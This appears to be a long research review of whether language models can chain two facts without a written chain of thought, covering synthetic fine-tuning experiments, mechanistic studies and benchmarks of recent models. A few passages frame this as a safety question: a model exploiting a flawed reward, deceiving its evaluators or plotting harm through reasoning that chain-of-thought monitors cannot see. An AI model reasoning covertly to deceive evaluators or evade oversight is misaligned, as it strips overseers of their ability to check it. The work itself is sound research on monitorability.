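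This count works even if the model remembers the documents poorly. If the model relies only on association, it should give about three wrong answers from the same document for every right one, whatever its accuracy. At 5% accuracy, that means about 12 right answers and 36 wrong ones from the same document. A model that combined the facts for 5% of the questions would give only about three such wrong answers. Nobody reported this count in the discussion, so the rerun doesn't settle the question.

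Even this count could mislead if the other couples changed from one document to the next. The paper describes them only as random. If each rewording used new ones, Showing would appear in every document about Russ and any other city in only a few, so association alone would favour the right city. A better experiment would keep the same four couples together in every document and shuffle the order of the facts.

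The 25% baseline may also be too low, because Llama 3 8B could answer only with one of the 243 test cities. If the other couples in the document came from all 693, about two-thirds of their cities would be unavailable as answers. A model that remembered the document perfectly and guessed among the document's available cities would be right about 59% of the time.

### How models guess from a prompt

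Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, made a similar comparison for facts in a prompt. One of their prompts stated that A is a species in genus B and that genus B belongs to family C, with artificial names in place of the letters. It ended with "Therefore, A is classified under the family", and the model had to supply C. They then added other chains of the same kind.

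Llama 2 7B did well when the prompt contained only one chain. Adding a second chain halved the probability it gave to the right answer. With up to five chains, the model gave the right answer about the same probability as the end of any other chain, so it was close to guessing among them. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also failed when the prompt contained distracting chains.

To see how this guessing might work, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on prompts with five chains of symbols. For roughly the first 400 training steps, it learned to pick the end of a chain but not how to choose the right chain. It could identify the ends because a bridge entity appears twice, once as the second item in a fact and once as the first. These two appearances cancelled out inside the network, leaving only the ends as likely answers.

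After about 800 steps, the network abruptly began to follow the right chain. Its first layer linked each item to the one before it. The second layer used A to find B, and the third used B to find C. This is real two-hop reasoning, because the network used the result of one lookup to make the next.

Llama 2 7B, the larger model, could learn this too. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with two chains each, it usually answered correctly even when a prompt contained five. A model guessing among the ends of the chains would have done worse as the number of chains grew. Fine-tuning can therefore correct Llama 2 7B's original failure, at least when the facts are in the prompt.

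These results are a reason for some caution about the in-prompt test with Russ and Hay. A model that picked a city from the prompt at random would be right 9.1% of the time, so an accuracy above zero doesn't show that Llama 3 8B combined the facts. But the two studies used different models and prompts, so the guessing that Guo and colleagues found doesn't show that Llama 3 8B was guessing too. Both studies used small models that are old by 2026 standards.

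Tests that put both facts in the prompt may matter more for safety than tests of memorized facts. In *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning*, the later version of their paper, Balesni and colleagues point out that a model reasoning about how to exploit a flawed reward or deceive its evaluators might have most of the relevant facts in its prompt. In that case, a failure to combine facts from separate training documents would do little to show that the model needs to write its reasoning down.

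### Related facts on the same web page

Pretraining text often puts related facts together. A page about an actor might name his wife and say where she was born, which could let a model give her birthplace without identifying her. To avoid such spurious successes, Yang and colleagues exclude questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

It is hard to tell from the distractor tests how strong such links are after pretraining. A long web page may resemble the documents with ten other couples, where accuracy was at chance. But pretraining data can repeat the same two facts on many pages with different surrounding text, which would make the right answer stand out. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their distractors were minimal compared with the variety of text that can separate two facts in pretraining.

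Shi's experiments on changing what a model knows give some indirect evidence that training text can improve two-hop scores without teaching a model to combine facts. One method, CaKE, adds practice questions written by another language model to the training text for each changed fact. In three models, CaKE scored 4 to 7 percentage points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on a mixed set of multi-hop questions, but the answer to many of those questions was the newly taught fact itself.

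On 213 questions that required the model to combine a new fact with an old one, CaKE scored 27%, 34% and 31% in the three models, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 30% in each. Shi found that all of CaKE's gains came from questions whose answers were in its training text. A higher two-hop score can therefore be misleading when the training text contains the answers, although this experiment did not test same-document training.

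The first version of the paper by Balesni and colleagues said that models could combine facts "only when" they had already seen them together. The later version says that such facts are *easier* to combine. The semi-synthetic test made this change necessary, because models in that test combined a new fact with an old one they had learned separately. If the same-document successes come from association, they show only that a model can repeat a connection someone has already written down, not that it can make a new one.

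## Why can a model combine a new fact with an old one but not two new facts?

The most likely reason is that the second fact in a chain must be stored in a form the model can look up from its own internal representation of the bridge entity, because a two-hop question doesn't name that entity. Pretraining stores many real facts this way, but brief fine-tuning often doesn't. Experiments on small models trained from scratch strongly support this explanation. Large pretrained models fit it less well, because they can sometimes use a new second fact too.

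### Nadia Hassan-Virtanen and Scala

For the semi-synthetic test in *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues made 17 small datasets, each linking about 20 invented people to real things. One dataset, for example, gave each person a favourite programming language. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on each dataset, using three random seeds per dataset. The training text contained only the new facts, with no two-hop examples. Across the datasets, they then asked 63 types of question about attributes of the real things, such as who created Nadia's favourite language or when it came out.

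| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The new fact (Nadia's favourite language) | Over 99% |
| The old fact (who created Scala) | About 65% |
| Both combined, without a chain of thought | About 20% |

The model could recall only about 65% of the old facts, so it would have scored about 64% even if it had combined facts perfectly. It scored a little under a third of that. Some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, but guessing alone can't explain why the loss was well below the loss on shuffled answers. Shi later got a similar score (17%) from the same model in this kind of test.

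Balesni and colleagues say that shortcuts could not produce a score above chance here. That is nearly right because the people are invented, but a name can still give a hint. One of their examples gives Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth as Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. A model could guess Finland from the name and then answer questions about Finland. Only some of the datasets can have this problem, since a surname gives no hint about, for example, a favourite programming language. Asking the model the same questions before fine-tuning would measure how much the names help.

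### Did the training settings make the difference?

The test with one new fact used quite different training from the test with two. These are the settings for Llama 3 8B:

| Setting | Two new facts | One new fact and one old |
|---|---|---|
| New facts in the training data | 1,386 | About 20 |
| Wordings of each fact | 30 | 1 |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 20 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00000075 |
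| Examples per training step | 16 | 4 |

Balesni and colleagues say in a footnote that, in preliminary tests, the learning rate, number of passes and rewordings did not explain the contrast. The footnote gives no figures and doesn't mention the number of new facts, which differed by a factor of about 70.

The learning rate may matter here. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, ran the experiment on which Balesni and colleagues based their semi-synthetic test. Their main model, OLMo-7B, learned new facts equally well at learning rates of 0.000003 and 0.00001, but was much worse at combining them with old facts at the higher rate. Balesni and colleagues used the higher rate in their tests of combining two new facts. The best rate differs between models, so this doesn't show that they chose badly, but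 a training setting can leave a model unable to build on a fact it has learned perfectly.

### Three explanations and where they disagree

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents the bridge entity differently as an output than as an input. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to form an internal state that produces "Hay" as the next output. When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from the word "Hay" as an input. A two-hop question requires the output state to work as an input, and nothing in the training made the two alike. A chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it. Wang and Sun attributed the reversal curse to a similar mismatch.

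This can't be the full explanation, because Scala is also an output when the model learns about Nadia. Something about Scala, or about the old facts involving it, must let the model combine the new fact with an old one.

The model may have a usable concept of Scala but not of Hay, because Scala appears in many pretraining texts and Hay appears in only two facts. Another possibility is that fine-tuning stores facts differently from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues mention this idea but object that it doesn't explain why a model can combine a new fact with an old one. Their objection assumes that both facts need the same kind of storage. If only the second fact needs to be stored the way pretraining stores it, one old fact is enough, provided that it comes second.

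The two ideas predict different results for a new fact about a familiar thing. Suppose a model learns that an invented person is the mayor of London, and we ask for the mayor of the city that contains Tower Bridge. If the model only needs a usable concept of the bridge entity, London, it should succeed, because it has seen London in many texts. The model should fail if the second fact, here who the mayor is, has to be an old one.

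### A second copy of each fact

The idea of special storage comes from work on grokking, in which a model fits its training data early but answers new questions correctly only after much more training. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts about 2,000 symbols and on two-hop questions about most of those facts. The model fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps. By then, it had never scored above 9.2% on new two-hop questions. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly. But even after 2 million steps, it had not learned to combine facts that it had seen only on their own.

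Wang and colleagues traced which internal states affected the answer and found that the lower layers looked up the bridge entity and the upper layers used it to look up the final answer. The upper layers therefore needed their own copy of any fact that served as a second step. The researchers suggest that the model formed this copy because doing so took less storage than memorizing the answers. With 7.2 two-hop questions for every fact, memorizing every fact and answer means storing 8.2 items per fact, while keeping two copies of each fact means storing at most two. A second copy saves no storage for a fact that appears only on its own, so training doesn't favor making one.

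More two-hop questions per fact sped up the change. With 18 per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. The total number of facts made little difference.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to compare two things, such as two people's ages, and these models could compare facts they had seen only on their own. The model can look up both facts at the same time in its lower layers, so it doesn't need a second copy of either. The failure therefore applies to chains, where one lookup depends on the result of another, and not to every use of two separately learned facts.

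Johnston and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring how much their small models could store. They compared three ways to answer every two-hop question for $N$ people and $R$ relations. The right-hand column shows the storage each one needs for 1,000 people and the study's 17 relations, ignoring details such as names and birth cities.

| Method | Bits needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
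| Memorize every two-hop answer | $N R^2 \log_2 N$ | 2.9 million |
| Store each fact twice | $2 N R \log_2 N$ | 340,000 |
| Store each fact once and reuse it | $N R \log_2 N$ | 170,000 |

An ordinary transformer can't easily use the third method without a chain of thought, because it can't return to an earlier layer. The results fit the second method best, but the researchers don't consider this conclusive. Their models held about 1.6 bits per weight on one-hop questions, below the expected two, and the fit was imperfect.

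The studies conflict on whether a fact works as the first step in the test if it never served as one in training. Johnston and colleagues found that it didn't. Zhang and colleagues later found that it eventually did, with over 80% accuracy. Model size may explain the difference, since Johnston and colleagues used models with at most 15 million weights, and many of these models were close to the limit of what they could store. The semi-synthetic result agrees with Zhang and colleagues, because the fact about Nadia's favourite language worked as a first step without having served as one in training.

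### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

Zhang and colleagues used the same design as Wang and colleagues but tested each position separately. Their eight-layer model could combine two facts only if the second had already served as a second step in training. They then examined the model's internal states to find out why.

Each question had three symbols, equivalent to "Russ, spouse, birthplace". By layer 5, the state at the "spouse" position strongly predicted Hay. In higher layers, the state at the "birthplace" position began to predict the final answer. The first step therefore ends, and the second begins, at roughly layer 5.

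The researchers next tested whether the model represents Hay the same way whichever fact leads to Hay. Suppose Hay is both Russ's spouse and Dana's boss. Using a method called patching, the researchers took the layer-5 state for Hay from the fact about Dana and put it into the question about Russ. If the model still gives Hay's birthplace, the two states are interchangeable.

Early in training, patching usually led to a wrong answer. Later it worked, first with states from facts that had appeared in two-hop training and then with states from facts that hadn't. Each improvement came at about the same time as an improvement on the matching kind of two-hop question. Adding random noise to the state instead lowered accuracy, so the model was relying on that state. This is good evidence that a new first fact can work once it produces the same internal representation of Hay as the old facts do,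 because the model has already learned the rest of the chain.

To study the second step, the researchers tried to predict the final layer's state from the layer-5 state using a linear function, which can rescale and mix the numbers in the state but can't look anything up. For one-hop questions the prediction was almost perfect, which suggests that the lower layers had already found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into an output. For two-hop questions the prediction was much worse.

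Blocking attention gave a consistent result. Accuracy on one-hop questions hardly changed when the researchers stopped the last position from drawing on the entity's position in layers 6 to 8, but accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero when they stopped it from drawing on the bridge entity in those layers.

Together, these tests explain why learning a fact doesn't make it usable as a second step. The lower layers can answer "Where was Hay born?" on their own, so training on that question doesn't force the upper layers to learn the answer. But the model can't work out where Russ's spouse was born unless the upper layers have learned it too.

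### Putting the missing fact in the upper half

Zhang and colleagues also tested this explanation by changing the training. In one experiment, they kept the ordinary training but also fed every fact directly into layer 5 and trained the upper four layers to answer it. The table shows approximate accuracy on two-hop questions, where a "new" fact is one that never appeared in two-hop training.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary training | Extra training of the upper half |
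|---|---|---|---|
| Old | New | Near 0% | Nearly 100% |
| New | Old | Over 80% | 6% |
| New | New | Near 0% | 4% |

The extra training almost completely removed the failure it targeted, but it also made the model worse at using new first facts. The researchers attribute this side effect to teaching the upper layers the same facts in two different forms. When they trained the two halves separately to avoid this, accuracy rose to 25% when only the first fact was new and to 15% when both were.

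The looped model is a neater solution, because both steps use the same four layers and one stored copy of each fact. This also forces the model to represent an entity similarly whether it reads the entity's name or retrieves it internally. The cosine similarity between the two representations was about zero in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing layers in this way lets a model combine facts it has seen only on their own, though the model took much longer to learn.

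The looped model also worked with real facts. Zhang and colleagues trained looped models from scratch on 16,184 facts from Wikidata5M, a large database of facts about real people and things. A GPT-style model reached 79% when only the second fact was new and 66% when both were new. A Llama-style model reached 74% and 62%.

The exact size of the benefit is uncertain. In the main results for invented facts, the looped model is 97% accurate when only the first fact is new and 84% accurate when both are, but an appendix reports about 80% and 60%. Even the lower figure for two new facts is far above the ordinary model's near-zero score.

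### Tower Bridge and the new mayor of London

These results fit both of Balesni and colleagues' tests. The semi-synthetic test puts the new fact first and the old one second, and the small model learned to combine facts in that order. The fully synthetic test uses two new facts, which the small model didn't learn to combine. If the explanation is right, a model should also fail when only the second fact is new, even if the bridge entity is as familiar as London.

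Feng and colleagues had already tested this in a large pretrained model, OLMo-7B, which they fine-tuned on facts about 20 invented people and 20 real cities. In the version where the new fact came first, the model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and had to say what language people in his city speak. In the version where the new fact came second, it learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and had to name the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple.

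To score the model, they ranked the possible answers by probability and recorded the right answer's position, counting from zero. A perfect model would average 0, and random ordering of 20 answers would average 9.5. They also repeated the training with some of the model's 32 layers frozen, so those layers could not learn the new facts.

| Layers that could learn | New fact first | New fact second |
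|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| Only the first 24 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| Only the last 8 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| None | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The prediction of complete failure was wrong for OLMo-7B. When all its layers were trained, the model usually ranked the right mayor near the top. But it did better when the new fact came first, as we would expect from the explanation. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B also did worse when the new fact came second, although they still improved with training.

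The experiments with frozen layers provide stronger support. Whenever the model could learn at all, it recalled the new facts perfectly, but it could use them as a second step only if the last eight layers had learned them. Freezing the first 24 layers improved the average position from 1.80 to 0.50. We would expect this if the lower layers normally learn a new fact and training then puts little pressure on the upper layers to learn it too. With the lower layers frozen, the upper layers had to store the fact.

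These results also cast doubt on one failed attempt to get a model to pass the fully synthetic test. Balesni and colleagues had forced Llama 3 8B to store marriages in layers 0 to 12 and birthplaces in layers 12 to 24. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, like OLMo-7B. If the two models work alike, layers 12 to 24 are mostly too early for the second step, so the birthplaces may still have been in the wrong layers.

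The partial success with new mayors is compatible with the idea of a usable concept. In Zhang and colleagues' small model, most bridge entities appeared in about 20 facts of their own, yet the model still failed with new second facts. OLMo-7B has a far richer set of associations for London, which may be why it can use a new fact about the city at least some of the time. The first step may also be unusually easy, because texts about Tower Bridge often mention London. Twenty cities are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and ranking the right answer near the top of a list of 20 on average is easier than giving the exact answer, which Balesni and colleagues required.

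### How pretraining could prepare the second step

If models need practice at using a fact as a second step, that practice must come from ordinary text. For example, a sentence might mention the creator of a company's main programming language without naming the language. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model that has already learned the underlying facts can predict such a sentence by combining them, and that training then strengthens the parts of the network that combine them.

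The researchers tested this with invented relations. They assigned a random animal to each of 20 real cities, such as a tiger to Tokyo. The model learned facts like "John Doe dax Tokyo" and implications like "John Doe wug the tiger", but no sentence stated which animal went with which city. The researchers then taught the model "dax" facts about new people and tested whether it could infer their animals.

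The models did much better when they learned the original facts before the implications, or at the same time, than when they learned the implications first. This fits the idea that a model learns to combine facts from an implication only if it already knows those facts. The models trained on the implications first still improved a little, which Feng and colleagues can't explain.

This experiment is close to a case of a large pretrained model combining two new facts, since both the person's city and the city's animal were new. The difference from Russ and Hay is that the model had learned the city-to-animal link by using it as a second step for other people. Zhang and colleagues' small model succeeded under the same condition.

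Feng and colleagues also tested what the model had learned from the implications. They measured how the weights changed during that training, then added the change to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same people. If the change included a general step from city to animal, the copy should favour the animals that matched its own cities. The average position of those animals improved from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 in a control. The change therefore included the general step, along with some memorized answers about particular people.

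It is unclear whether real text contains enough practice of this kind. Wang and colleagues' models needed several two-hop questions for every fact. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.5 per fact for a set of multi-step questions based on Wikipedia. If pretraining text is similarly sparse, models may never learn to use many real facts as a second step. This could be why Llama 3 8B recalled 65% of the old facts but answered only 20% of the two-hop questions.

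*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) also distinguishes "active" facts, which a model can use in further inferences, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall. How easily a linear function could read a fact from the model before fine-tuning was a better predictor than recall of whether the fact was active. The study tests a different kind of inference from two-hop chains, but it supports the idea that old facts vary in how usable they are.

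### Teaching a model that Hay is Hay

Identity statements such as "Hay is Hay" let small models combine separately learned facts, and they directly target the mismatch between input and output. *Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) calls repeating an entity a "zero-hop" task because the answer is already in the question.

*Feature Resemblance* (2026) offers a proof of why this can work in a simplified transformer. Let the vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ represent Russ, Hay and Showing. If the model has learned only that Hay leads to Showing, we can write the lookup for birthplaces as a matrix:

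$$W = c\,b^\top \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad W a = (b^\top a)\,c$$

The model can infer that Russ's spouse was born in Showing only if $b^\top a$, the overlap between its representations of Russ and Hay, is well above zero. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" leaves the two representations almost perpendicular, so the overlap is close to zero. If "Hay is Hay" is added to the training data, the model must output "Hay" for both Russ and Hay, and training moves their representations closer together. The model can then use what it has learned about Hay's birthplace to answer questions about where Russ's spouse was born.

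The paper proves that, in this simplified setting, two-hop reasoning succeeds with identity statements and fails without them. Other models have learned to combine facts from two-hop examples alone, so identity statements aren't necessary in general.

The proof also suggests a limitation. The model reaches Showing because it treats Russ as similar to Hay, not because it first finds Hay and then looks up her birthplace. This works if Russ is linked only to a spouse, but if he also has a boss, a friend and a neighbour, his representation can't closely resemble all of theirs at once. This may be why accuracy fell in the small-model experiments as the number of first-step relations rose from one to nine.

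When a page repeats a name, the model has to predict a word that appeared earlier on the page, which may have an effect similar to training on identity statements. That could give Scala an advantage over Hay, though this is speculation. A direct test would add "Hay is Hay" to the original data about the 693 couples and leave everything else unchanged. The identity bridge has worked in small models, but it might not work here, since the plain version failed when Ma and colleagues tried it for reversal in a pretrained Llama model.

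## Can models combine real-world facts without writing out the steps?

Recent models can answer many, though far from all, two-hop questions about real facts without writing out the steps. They sometimes succeed even when the questions are chosen so that a memorized association is unlikely to supply the answer. On one such test, GPT-4 got about one question in ten right and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got six in ten. These results refute the claim that language models lack any general ability to combine facts without a chain of thought. They are much weaker evidence about Russ and Hay, because real facts differ from facts that a model has just learned in fine-tuning.

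### The compositionality gap

A model can get a two-hop question wrong just because it doesn't know one of the facts. To separate ignorance from a failure to combine, Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in a paper published in 2023, before anyone called the failure a curse:

$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{two-hop questions answered correctly, with both facts known}}{\text{all two-hop questions with both facts known}}$$

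Suppose a model is given 1,000 two-hop questions. It can state both facts correctly for 800 of them, and it answers 480 of those 800 correctly. Its gap is 40%, the share of the 800 it gets wrong. The other 200 questions don't count, so learning more facts isn't enough to close the gap. Press and colleagues found a significant gap in several models.

### Who founded the Centurians' record label?

In *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues ran a similar test alongside their experiments with invented people. They report testing 19 models but list 18. The missing one may be from the Claude 4 family, which they mention but don't list. The questions came from a set of 71,569 that Biran and colleagues compiled in 2024. One example is who founded the record label of a band called The Centurians.

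The researchers drew 1,500 questions at random for each model and asked them with and without a chain of thought. They scored a model on a two-hop question only if it had answered both of the underlying one-hop questions correctly. They left out reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, because they couldn't always stop these models from reasoning before answering.

They also removed questions that a model could answer with a piece missing. One partial version left out the first entity ("Who is the founder of the record label?"), and the other left out the first relation ("Who is the founder of The Centurians?"). If a model still named the right person, it might not have needed both steps to answer the full question.

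The models did worse without a chain of thought, though the gap may have narrowed as models grew. Results also varied a lot by category, meaning the pair of relations being combined, such as a person's country of citizenship and that country's head of state. Many models scored zero in most categories without a chain of thought, but with one, all except the Qwen 2.5 models had some success in at least half.

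A model that could combine any two facts it knew should not score zero in most categories. The successes could come from an ability to combine facts that works only for some relations, or from answers the model memorized because people often write about those combinations. Comparisons between models are rough because each model was scored on a different set of questions, and models that knew more obscure facts were also tested on them.

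### "Imagine" and Yoko Ono

In another of the paper's examples, the model must name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Many texts about the song mention Yoko Ono, so a model could go straight from the song to her name without identifying John Lennon.

The partial questions catch some of these shortcuts. A model that answers "Yoko Ono" when asked for the spouse of "Imagine" has probably linked the two directly, so the filter drops the question. But Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can't detect when a model has memorized the answer to the complete question from its training text. The filter can also drop questions that a model answers by reasoning, because it might take the spouse of "Imagine" to mean the singer's spouse and work out the answer in two steps.

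Yang and colleagues looked for shortcuts in the training text instead of in the model's answers. They removed questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training, which would exclude the pair "Imagine" and Ono regardless of how a model responded. They also removed questions that a model could answer by guessing or by matching part of the wording.

Their measure, latent composability, is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly without written steps when it knows both facts. It is the compositionality gap subtracted from one. The best models' scores depended heavily on the bridge entity:

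| Bridge entity | Latent composability | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 80% | 20% |
| A year | 5% | 95% |

With a spread this wide, an average over all questions is not very informative because it depends heavily on the mix of questions. A test with equal numbers of country and year questions would give about 43%, while one with nine country questions for every year question would give about 73%.

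Yang and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. The bridge entity appeared there more often for the types of question that models answered well, which suggests that the trouble with years arises at least partly in the first step. This doesn't explain why years are harder. One possible reason is that writers often refer to a country indirectly, as in "the capital of her home country", but rarely to a year, so pretraining may give a model much more practice at using a country as an intermediate step. This is speculation, but it fits the experiments on small models, which could use a fact as a second step only after practice.

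### Nikola Tesla and the periodic table

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt took a different approach to shortcuts by building questions from unrelated facts. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Few people have had a reason to write about Tesla and that element together.

Most of the questions start with a numerical fact, such as an atomic number or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. That number then identifies an element, a state (by the order in which it joined the union) or the winner of an award in a particular year. Three-hop questions add another link. For example, one uses Michael Faraday's age at death to pick a year, asks who won Best Actor for a film released that year, and then asks when the winner was born.

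To limit guessing, Greenblatt chose question templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The intermediate answers met the same threshold. Greenblatt also avoided descriptions that work almost like names. "The 17th US president" so often introduces Andrew Johnson that a model may treat it as another name for him, which would turn a two-hop question into a one-hop question.

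Missing knowledge can't explain many of the failures, at least for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the model on which Greenblatt checked this. It answered 99.7% of the one-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason first.

The headline scores come from prompts with filler tokens, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. The table shows accuracy without written reasoning.

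| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, with filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. Guessing could explain the 3.9%, and Opus 4's 7% is not much higher. Gemini 3 Pro's scores are far too high to be explained by guessing. They are also striking because most of the bridge entities are numbers, and Yang and colleagues had found that models struggled when the bridge entity was a year.

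Gemini scored 60% on two-hop questions. If each extra link had the same chance of success, it would score 36% on three-hop questions (0.6 × 0.6), close to its actual 34%. It would also score about 22% on four-hop questions, but every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance on those. The templates differ between lengths, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that something besides occasional mistakes at each link limits the models, possibly a lack of layers in which to perform another lookup.

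### Hidden reasoning, filler and other objections

Greenblatt raised the most serious doubt about the Gemini result, which is that the model might occasionally have reasoned without the service returning the text. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt started the model's reply and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt put the chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%. The near-chance scores on four-hop questions support that low estimate, since a model that was writing out its steps should have answered many of those correctly too. Greenblatt also capped responses at 20 tokens, and raising the cap made little difference.

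One commenter had assumed that the 60% was for an immediate answer and learned about the 300 filler numbers only later in the post. Greenblatt replied that the filler is fixed and irrelevant to the question, and that Gemini still gets 46% without it. Because the numbers are the same for every question, they can't contain the intermediate answer. They only give the model more positions at which to run the same layers, and don't let it return to an earlier layer as a chain of thought does.

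Other readers asked why Opus 4 scored higher than the newer Opus 4.5. One reply suggested that Opus 4.5 might be a smaller model, since it costs a third as much. Scores also depend on which facts are tested. On a subset built from better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, leaving them nearly even. Greenblatt tentatively explains this by suggesting that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, and the subset has no questions about them.

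A more basic objection was that a model plotting something harmful would rarely need to connect facts as unrelated as Tesla's age and the periodic table. Greenblatt largely agreed and expected the necessary facts to be much more closely associated, but doubted that they would be in the prompt during the model's best opportunities. Balesni and colleagues think that most of them might be.

### Adding facts is easier than chaining them

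In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought, and set up questions on the forecasting site Manifold to test this. One was whether, by 2026, a model could give the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right all 128 times.

But this question has no bridge entity, so a model can look up both numbers at the same time and then add them. Gao's harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, so the model has to finish the sum before looking up the element. Opus 4.5 got this wrong all 128 times. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without.

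Greenblatt then wrote larger sets of both kinds of question. To help the models, Greenblatt repeated the question five times in the prompt for Opus 4.5 and added filler to the prompt for Gemini. The table gives each model's accuracy with these prompts.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Add two facts, then name the element with that number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

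The drop for Opus 4.5 resembles what Wang and colleagues found in small transformers, which could compare two separately learned facts but not chain them.

### Open models and GPT-6 Astra

Later in 2026, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks found in *Reading Between the Dots* that filler also helps models whose weights anyone can download. In one task, models had to give a particular letter of an answer, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana, India. Filler raised accuracy from 61% to 70% for DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% for Kimi K2. These scores are higher than Gemini's on Greenblatt's questions, but the task is easier because the second step is spelling and there are at most 26 possible answers, some much more common than others.

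OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed the largest improvement. Subramani wrote 24 multi-hop questions and asked Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each question at least 20 times, instructing them to give the final answer immediately. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any of the 540 responses from each model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

The most informative questions are four versions of the same puzzle. The answer is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and the versions differ in how directly they identify the city.

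| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the river described as the longest one through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

A model might guess the inventor without working out the city, because few airports are named after inventors. But if Astra had relied on that alone, it should have done equally well on all four versions. The low scores are less clear because 20% could be luck, since most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves about seven likely elements. The difference between 70% and 62% is also too small to mean much with 50 tries each.

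Guessing is less likely to explain the results on another pair of questions, which ask for a famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as a certain grain. Astra answered both correctly every time, even when it had to identify a country from its flag, a drink from the country and the grain from the drink. Sol answered them correctly 0% and 5% of the time.

Subramani estimates that Astra can handle roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The estimate comes from an informal study of a few questions, and repeating a question 20 times doesn't show how a model would do on similar ones. But Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized the answers.

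*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports an even larger improvement on a task called n-hop lookup, with chains of up to ten hops. GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra 100%. The name suggests that the prompt supplies the facts. If so, the scores are weak evidence of how well the models combine facts recalled from their weights. Greenblatt measured how much supplying the facts matters by giving Opus 4.5 tables of all those it needed. With the question and tables repeated, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and over 75% of the four-hop ones.

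Subramani suspects Astra's architecture is responsible. Astra reportedly passes its internal state through some of its layers more than once, like the looped transformers that learned to combine separately learned facts in small experiments. A second pass would let the model try again to look up a fact after finding the bridge entity. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, but Subramani finds this explanation unsatisfying because it doesn't include a mechanism. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, cautions that the press report of looping may be based on a misunderstanding of the technique. Raschka adds that a larger ordinary model also does more computation before each token, so a jump in latent reasoning doesn't prove that a model is looped.

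### Two routes through the same network

None of these tests can show which route a model took to a particular answer. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a network influence each other and the final answer. They found circuits that carry out true two-hop reasoning alongside circuits that take a shortcut.

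For the question about "Imagine", a model like this could have one pathway from the song to Lennon to Ono and another directly from the song to Ono, and both would make "Ono" more likely. Asking whether the model had reasoned or remembered would then be misleading, because it would have done both. Tests that exclude shortcuts measure how well the two-hop pathway works alone, so their results may be worse than the model's performance on ordinary questions.

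Biran and colleagues found that models answering two-hop questions identify the bridge entity in early layers and perform the second step in later ones, but that the later layers often don't use the bridge entity even when the model has found it. Copying an internal state from a late layer into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. We would expect this if the model had stored the second fact too early in the network to use it on the first pass, as in the experiments on small models and new facts.

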